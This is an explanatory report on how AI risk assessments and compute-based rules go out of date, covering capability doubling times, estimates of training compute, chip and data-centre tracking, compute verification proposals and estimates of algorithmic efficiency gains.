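# How assessments and rules on AI risk are kept up to date as computing power and AI capabilities advance

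## Why assessments of AI risk go out of date

An assessment of AI risk describes what AI systems can do at a given time, what harm could follow and how well the known safeguards work. Expert panels write these assessments for governments, and the companies that build the systems write their own before releasing a new model. Legislators and company boards rely on them to decide which models need extra testing and which should stay unreleased. Most assessments concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Which models count as frontier therefore changes as companies release more capable ones.

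In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that run up to research level (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, put the best score at 88%. Both figures were correct, but by July the February figure no longer described the most capable models.

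### How developers build a frontier model

Developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers) goes through an enormous body of text and other data, predicting each next piece, and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers a little after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it did not see in training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. The exponential of the loss is the *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities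 for pacing the frontier* that loss describes only the raw pretrained model.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, produces most of what users recognise as an AI assistant. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the reward is easy to compute and fairly reliable. This stage is meant to teach models to solve science problems, write software and behave helpfully and honestly.

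Once a model is in use, each task takes further computation, known as *inference compute*. Developers have found that using more of it, so that the model writes out long chains of intermediate reasoning, gives much better answers on hard problems. They also connect models to memory, web browsers and whole computers, which turns a model into an agent that can carry out a task over many steps. A model's ability can therefore rise after its training has ended, with no change to the model itself, because somebody gave it better tools or more time. Testers use tools, prompts and inference compute to bring out a model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. If they do too little of it, their results may already be out of date when they record them.

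Each new generation of models benefits from better hardware, more spending on computation and better algorithms. Bengio and colleagues treat hardware and spending together as "compute" and count data as a separate driver. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while their development costs have grown about 3.5-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that better chips, and better use of them, contribute only about 1.4-fold a year and that higher spending accounts for the rest. This estimate is rough because the cost figure also includes staff and data.

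*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Past data suggest that it improves about threefold a year, but are consistent with anything between twofold and sixfold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, or between tenfold and thirtyfold given the uncertainty about efficiency. Counting only chips and operations captures the fivefold growth in training compute but misses the gain in efficiency.

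### Measurements, judgements and rules

Assessments contain measurements of capability and judgements of risk, and rules rest on both. These do not age at the same speed.

The measurements in a risk assessment go out of date fastest. Most come from *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do rather than what it usually does or what harm results. Some testers report a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Others prefer a *capability index*, a single score that combines many benchmarks by estimating model ability and test difficulty together. Either result applies only to a particular model with particular tools, and the next strong release can surpass it within weeks.

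An assessment of AI risk depends on more than test scores. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The danger also depended on whether novices could get the necessary materials and laboratory skills, which Bengio and colleagues found hard to assess. Such an assessment may hold for several generations of models, or it may suddenly understate or overstate the risk. For example, it would overstate the risk if safeguards improved or laboratory supplies were more tightly controlled.

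Legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. A law can therefore still be in force when the models its drafters had in mind are no longer used. A *compute threshold*, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, doesn't account for what developers gain by using more compute for inference. A *capability threshold* is a stated ability that triggers a stated safeguard or decision once a model has it. This kind of threshold goes out of date less easily because it names the ability itself, but someone has to measure that ability, so the rule is only as current as the latest good test.

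In this field, "scientific consensus" is most useful as a term for documented agreement together with documented disagreement, a weaker standard than unanimity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both, and its members affirm broad agreement with the text without having to endorse every point. In the February report, for instance, most experts agreed that AI systems could write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks, but they disagreed on whether progress up to 2030 would stall, slow down, continue or accelerate. The report presents all four as plausible.

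The experts' disagreements will probably stay current longer than their points of agreement. Four scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration are hard to refute for several years, but they don't give much help to a legislator who has to choose a number this spring. Experts who want their text to last have some reason to be vague, because the precise findings that a regulator could use go out of date sooner.

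### The evidence dilemma

Both panels call the resulting problem an *evidence dilemma*. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on the possibility that evidence may arrive too late for the decisions that need it. Its members still consider the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of the responses they list are ways to improve measurement, such as making tests harder and tracking AI systems after release.

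Many people worry more about acting too soon than too late. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) disagree with them but quote several in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Martin Casado, an investor, would leave existing law alone until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence for policies that are "highly committal".

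A rule that fits this year's models can burden the wrong developers next year, and laws are hard to repeal. Bengio and colleagues warn against overreacting to technical advances that may never lead to practical applications.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a certain use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a large model, document its risks or report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. If a registration rule covers too many companies, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork. Without such rules, the evidence may not emerge, because companies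 disclose selectively. A record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

This argument seems to me strong against a demand to wait for proof before doing anything, but weaker against the narrower position of Bommasani and co-authors, who object mainly to highly committal policies. Process rules also vary a lot in the burden they impose. An independent risk assessment of every frontier model takes much more work than a form, although Casper and colleagues can fairly reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. The harder problem is that a process rule needs a trigger. If the trigger is an amount of training compute, it will go out of date like any other compute threshold, and the register will omit the unusually efficient models that regulators would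 most like to know about.

### A simple timing model

It is possible to put rough numbers on how quickly an assessment falls behind. *Assessment lag* is the time between the newest evidence in an assessment and the moment someone relies on it. Suppose that capability on some measure doubles every d months and that the lag is L months. Since the evidence closed, the measure has grown by a factor of

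2^(L/d)

If a report's writers stop admitting evidence two months before publication and the next edition comes out twelve months after it, the report is 2 months behind on its first day and 14 months behind on its last. The time horizon on software tasks is a convenient measure of how quickly AI capabilities double. Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months, the UN panel's members cite a range of four to seven months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, from the evaluation group METR, arrive at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

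| Moment of use | Lag | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 | Growth if d = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Six months later | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 4.7 times |
| Twelve months later | 14 months | 4 times | 11 times | 15 times |

Growth rises from 4 times to 15 when d is roughly halved, because d is in the exponent and halving it squares the result. Publishing twice as often would not fully offset the faster doubling. By the time a six-monthly report was replaced, the measure would have grown 4.7 times, slightly more than for an annual report under the slower doubling. If the writers wanted the measure to no more than double while people relied on their text, then with a doubling time of 3.6 months the report would be good for about seven weeks after publication.

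The example is close to real practice. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 using evidence from before December 2025, so a reader in December 2026 is relying on evidence at least a year old, which corresponds to growth of between 3 and 10 times. The previous edition came out in January 2025 and was first updated that October. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *First key update* (2025), links that update to the technology's rapid progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to follow its *Preliminary Report* with an annual report to inform a meeting in May 2027, and with shorter briefs on fast-moving issues before then.

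The model is crude because it treats progress as smooth, whereas capability rises in steps as companies release AI models. It also works only for a measure without a ceiling. When the UN panel's members wrote, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of 2,500 questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months, doubling about every six months. A score of 45% can double only once more. Perhaps most importantly, d is itself a measurement and also goes out of date. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate at which a measured quantity grows. An assessment finished just before one will be wrong about both the current level and the future rate.

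### Growth in a measure and growth in risk

Even if the time horizon has grown fifteenfold since a report's evidence cutoff, AI is not necessarily fifteen times as dangerous, or even fifteen times as capable. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares measures of AI capability with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, whereas no measure of AI capability has that property. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much better. Although time horizons are measured in hours and so look like a proper scale, nobody knows whether going from one hour to two adds as much capability, let alone as much danger, as going from one week to two.

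Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so developers can train models on them heavily, and progress elsewhere may well have been slower. A long time horizon for software does not show how well a model would guide a novice through laboratory work.

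Success in a test also differs from success in use. In the February report, the best agents managed tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but tasks of only about 25 minutes at 80%. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years to reach ordinary clinics. Such delays slow the harms that come from wide adoption, such as job losses. They protect much less against misuse, because criminals don't seek regulatory approval and attackers can often retry a method that fails half the time.

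The practical effects of a capability can also grow faster than the score used to measure it. CyberGym is a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score rose from 66.6% to 83.1% between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about a quarter. Meanwhile, Firefox's developers made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for flaws in the browser. The CyberGym score also doesn't show whether a model will make software users safer, as Firefox's fixes did, or less safe, as it would if an attacker used it to find flaws in software that nobody maintains.

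## Measuring training compute, chips and data centres

Training compute is an attractive measure because it leaves physical traces. Somebody has to buy the chips, house them and power them for weeks. But AI companies seldom publish the figure, so outside researchers estimate it from the size of the model or the machines that trained it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

The first method needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network, and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trained. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, or another 4 FLOP. So

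training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula counts only these *active* parameters. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

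Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, they together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish the run above in 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

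The run uses 16.7 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract in 2024 in the low $2s per hour. At $2 per hour, the run costs about $33 million, so compute can also be roughly estimated from a reported training cost.

### How errors carry through

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so an error in any one input changes the result by the same factor. The table shows what an outsider would conclude about the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP run if they got one input wrong.

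| Input | True value | Outsider's guess | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 300 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed per chip | 10^15 (16-bit) | 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Time | 69 days | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |

Independent errors partly cancel. If an estimator knows each of three inputs to within a factor of 1.3, the estimate could be up to 2.2 times too high, but the likely error is nearer a factor of 1.6. Often the errors are not independent. An estimator who has no figure for the number of tokens may assume a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The number of parameters then enters the formula twice, so a guess that is 1.4 times too high nearly doubles the result.

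Estimates of training compute can easily go wrong by assuming the wrong numerical precision. Chips like the H100 do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and an outsider who knows how many chips the developer used, and for how many days, may still not know which format it used.

Reinforcement learning uses additional compute, which the first formula omits if the estimator counts only pretraining tokens. Suppose the model generates 10 trillion tokens while attempting tasks and the developer then trains it on all of them. Generating the tokens takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on them takes 6, which adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, two thirds of the compute used in the original run. Developers rarely disclose how many tokens this stage produced or how many they kept for training.

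### Counting chips

Hardware is easier to track than training because chip makers report their finances to shareholders. Epoch AI's database of chip sales draws on financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the database's first release, in January 2026, covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

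An *H100 equivalent* is a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing each chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53. Simply counting chips would therefore understate growth in computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips through the manufacturer Broadcom rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that their combined computing power doubled, because the average chip was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

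The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy chips, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

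An earlier figure from Epoch AI suggests faster growth, with total computing capacity increasing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubling every seven months. The two figures are compatible because the newer figure covers the chips added each quarter, while the earlier one covers the whole stock over a period that includes the surge of 2023. The difference between them therefore does not show that growth has slowed.

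Performance per dollar and per watt has also improved, but only by about a quarter a year. This rate follows from data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Computing performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs each doubled every year.

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how much work a chip can do for users. When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the speeds of memory and of the links between chips often matter more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index that takes these speeds into account. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines this index with the sales data and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.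 An assessor who tracked only FLOP per second would therefore have substantially underestimated the growth in how much agent work the world's chips can do.

Customs records show roughly where AI chips go. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes.

### Power, satellite images and permits

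The same hardware can also be measured by the electrical power it needs. Epoch AI estimates the world total by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. This gives about 30 gigawatts for all the chips sold up to 2025.

Analysts can also estimate a company's chip count from its power use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That would mean 1.3 million H100 equivalents if all its chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation, and estimates 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of this uncertainty is over what the power figure covers. OpenAI probably meant the power drawn by its computers,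 but if it meant the whole building, including cooling, the estimate falls by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7.

As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from rental prices and OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion. The result was 1.64 million, close to the first estimate. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave results that differed by about a third. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. By that figure, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in OpenAI's memo could explain the gap.

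For individual sites, building permits record what a developer intends to build, and satellite images show how much has been built. Epoch AI uses both to track the computing power, electricity use and construction dates of large data centres. On its figures, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The last column below shows how long the illustrative run would take if it used the whole site, calculated with the second formula and assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

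| Date | Record holder | H100 equivalents | Time for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 167 hours |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 56 hours |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 35 hours |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 22 hours |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,100,000 | 15 hours |

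In November 2026 Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 first, and put the capacity of Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's.

These methods differ in how early they give warning. Construction is visible well before a site opens, and Epoch AI already lists sites that it expects to reach between 2 and 4 million H100 equivalents in late 2027 or early 2028. Sales data come later. Epoch AI's estimate of quarterly growth, published at the end of October 2026, relied on Nvidia accounts that ran only to July, although the chips in those accounts may not have been in use until the autumn. An estimate of a model's training compute usually comes last, after the model's release.

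### What the hardware does not reveal

A million chips could be training one very large model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions, and these uses look much the same from outside the data centre. The leading developers also use only a minority of the world's AI chips. In an analysis of who uses AI compute, Epoch AI concludes that most of it probably does not go to frontier AI. OpenAI's compute amounts to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, whereas Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by the end of 2025. "OpenAI's compute" is also ambiguous, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

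The number of chips a company has is now a very poor guide to how much compute it uses in a single training run. Anthropic had over a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's model. By the second formula, a million of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. An outsider can infer from a fleet of that size that the company could have trained a model with much more compute than that, but not whether it did.

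Pretraining compute used to be a fair proxy for the whole training effort. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how that changed in 2025. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, but OpenAI did not follow it. Its previous large model, GPT-4.5, had disappointed many users, and the Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. An observer who relied on a 10^27 FLOP run as the sign of the next big advance would have recognised that advance too late.

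### Claude's training compute and the trend line

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used under 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Without this clarification, outsiders could have attributed the gap between their estimates and Anthropic's figure to reinforcement learning.

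There had been an earlier correction of this kind. Willison (2025) reproduces a note from March 2025 in which a writer says Anthropic told them after publication that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, which may be one reason estimates for 2026 came out high.

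Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public information, replied to backslashN's post with a revision that shows how much the first formula's result depends on its inputs. Nesov had initially put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier estimate. Nesov also now suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. Without a statement from the company, outsiders had little way of choosing between the two sets of inputs.

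Forecasters and expert panels rely on trends calculated from estimates like these, including the fivefold annual growth in training compute. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives that growth rate a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the trend line would be too high but the growth rate would still be correct. However, the errors are probably larger for recent models. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and number of training tokens in 2020, so anyone could apply the formula, whereas the training compute of recent closed models must largely be inferred.

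If the earliest estimate on a trend line is right and the latest is four times too high, apparent growth of fivefold a year over five years would really be 3.8-fold a year, just outside Epoch AI's interval. Over two years, it would be only 2.5-fold a year. The error is therefore largest for anyone who uses the last few models to judge whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down, which is what people updating an assessment want to know. If training compute grew more slowly than people thought, better algorithms must account for more of the gain in capability, because correcting the compute estimates doesn't change how capable the models are.

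Kaplan's statement does not overturn the whole trend, because it concerns only "most" of one company's models. As Nesov points out, the company's largest models (Mythos and Fable) may well have used more compute. The statement also does not concern the biggest known run, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But it is now doubtful that a trend line through the largest training runs also describes the most capable models. A list of the biggest runs of 2026 could leave out several frontier models.

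### Where better data could come from

Voluntary disclosure is the quickest source of information on training compute. One blog post corrected estimates that outsiders had spent months refining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage but thinks the issue is now too important for secrecy. Other companies may weigh this differently. The disclosure was also limited, because an upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOPs for most of a year's models doesn't tell researchers how much compute any one model used. Anthropic has separately begun to publish how it divides its compute, but outsiders can't work out the size of a particular training run from that.

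Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used, the person or agent responsible and, for research jobs, the code and data. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI research, but an auditor could also use the log to add up the chip-hours behind any one model. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, staff could hide work from executives, and a company could stay technically honest by moving research onto outside hardware or giving it a harmless label. They therefore want misreporting to carry legal liability.

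A legal duty to report prevents companies from choosing when to disclose, but it does not ensure that their figures are correct. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three have relied on developers' own figures. None had set up an independent technical way to check whether the figures were accurate or whether a company had reported all its training runs.

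Cloud providers could supply such a check fairly soon. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, which would be hard to miss in billing records. A customer could split the work between providers, so regulators would have to combine records. The approach suits OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their computing power. A bigger problem than splitting is that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI get most of theirs from their parent companies, whose records would not be an independent check.

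Hardware-based verification would depend less on anyone's honesty. Software that analyses power consumption, network traffic and chip activity has already identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate.

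The more ambitious proposal is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip. H100s already have FLOP counters, but these are for debugging and the operator can access them through the firmware. A secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If chip makers had begun in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, the meters would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034.

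Until then, inspectors can do some of the checks by hand. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that people could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras straight away if governments allowed it. They also describe "compute accounting", a way to check what the chips are used for. The operator keeps a register of all jobs, and a verifier reruns a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

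This last step is much harder for smaller training runs. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year. The verifier must account for all but 8% of them to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, and for all but 2% to rule out the illustrative run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could hold the error in a company's figures to about 6%, which in this data centre would leave enough chip-hours unexplained for three runs of the smaller size.

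For that reason backslashN considers Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, and newer methods cut this to a third, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. An inspector would have a reasonable chance of finding such a run, as long as the methods do not improve much further.

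## Algorithmic progress and what it does to compute figures

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic credits better algorithms with much of AI's recent gain in capability, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a news report from Taiwan's 自由時報. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow, 凤凰网 reports. The same number of FLOP therefore produces more capability each year, so any comparison of training runs from different years needs to correct for algorithmic progress.

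Effective compute supplies that correction:

effective compute = C × g^t

Effective compute is C × g^t, where C is training compute, g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years since a base year. Suppose the base year is 2024 and a developer trains a model in 2026 on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If g is 3, the effective compute is 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what a developer using 2024 methods would have needed to match the model. If g is 6, it is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. After two years, the choice of g changes the result by a factor of four, as much as Nesov's revision changed the estimate for Opus 4.

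The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because g also includes the effect of better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suspects that data account for most of g.

### How researchers estimate g

Nobody can observe g directly. Researchers take the growth in capability, subtract what the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the simplest case, two models reach the same score, the second t years after the first:

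g = (FLOP for the earlier model ÷ FLOP for the later model)^(1/t)

If the first took 10^25 FLOP and the second, two years later, took 10^24, then g is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

Such pairs are scarce. Companies keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round the second problem with a capability index that combines 38 benchmarks. They assume that

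capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, so that only the compute varies. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. With that value, ten times as much compute raises the index by 0.39, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. They then calculate b for models at the frontier and find that it rises by 0.297 a year, so

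g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This can be checked against the growth in compute. The index for the best models rises by about 0.55 a year. If better methods contribute 0.3 of that rise, compute has to contribute the remaining 0.25, which would require training compute to grow 4.5-fold a year. This is close to the fivefold annual growth other researchers have measured.

The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only 12 models, all from one company. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone would make g about 4, and using the Llama 3.1 models alone would make it about 20. An error in k affects g in two ways. If k is low, compute explains less of the progress, so b must have risen faster, and matching each rise in b would also have taken more compute. Across the three generations, the range for g runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

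Errors in the compute figures also carry over to g. If the estimate for the newest model in a two-year series is four times too high, the true g is twice the calculated one, so 12 instead of 6.

### Three, six or sixty times a year

The figure of about 3 comes from an earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. Bengio and colleagues still relied on this study in February 2026 for their range of two- to sixfold, although its data ended before the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI lists a recalculation with updated data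 that widened the interval to 1.5- to 64-fold.

The figures of 3 and 6 probably differ partly because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, while the benchmark scores in the 2025 study also reflect some of the gains from reinforcement learning. Early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much training compute for the same score on some science and mathematics tests. But neither study could measure reinforcement learning properly, because developers publish so little about the compute it uses.

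The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026) found that progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period studied, while the compute that individual developers needed for the same capability differed by up to 61 times. A single industry-wide g can therefore be badly wrong for any one company. The 2026 study also attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. This is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's account, but the study predates most of the Claude models he had in mind.

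The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median level gave a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

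The individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic objected that the highest results came from a few inefficient models, particularly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly used enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. Any competent developer who later reached the same score would then seem to have made a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 with far less compute about a week after Grok 3's release, and it is implausible that the field's methods improved that much in a week. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, g would be 5^12, or 244 million.

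Scher reran the analysis without the two suspect models. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim that those models drove the results. The critic still thought the figures were too high, because newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models use inference compute in place of some training compute. But the critic also thought 3 was too low. The two ended up with similar forecasts for the following year, 20-fold from Scher and about 13-fold from the critic.

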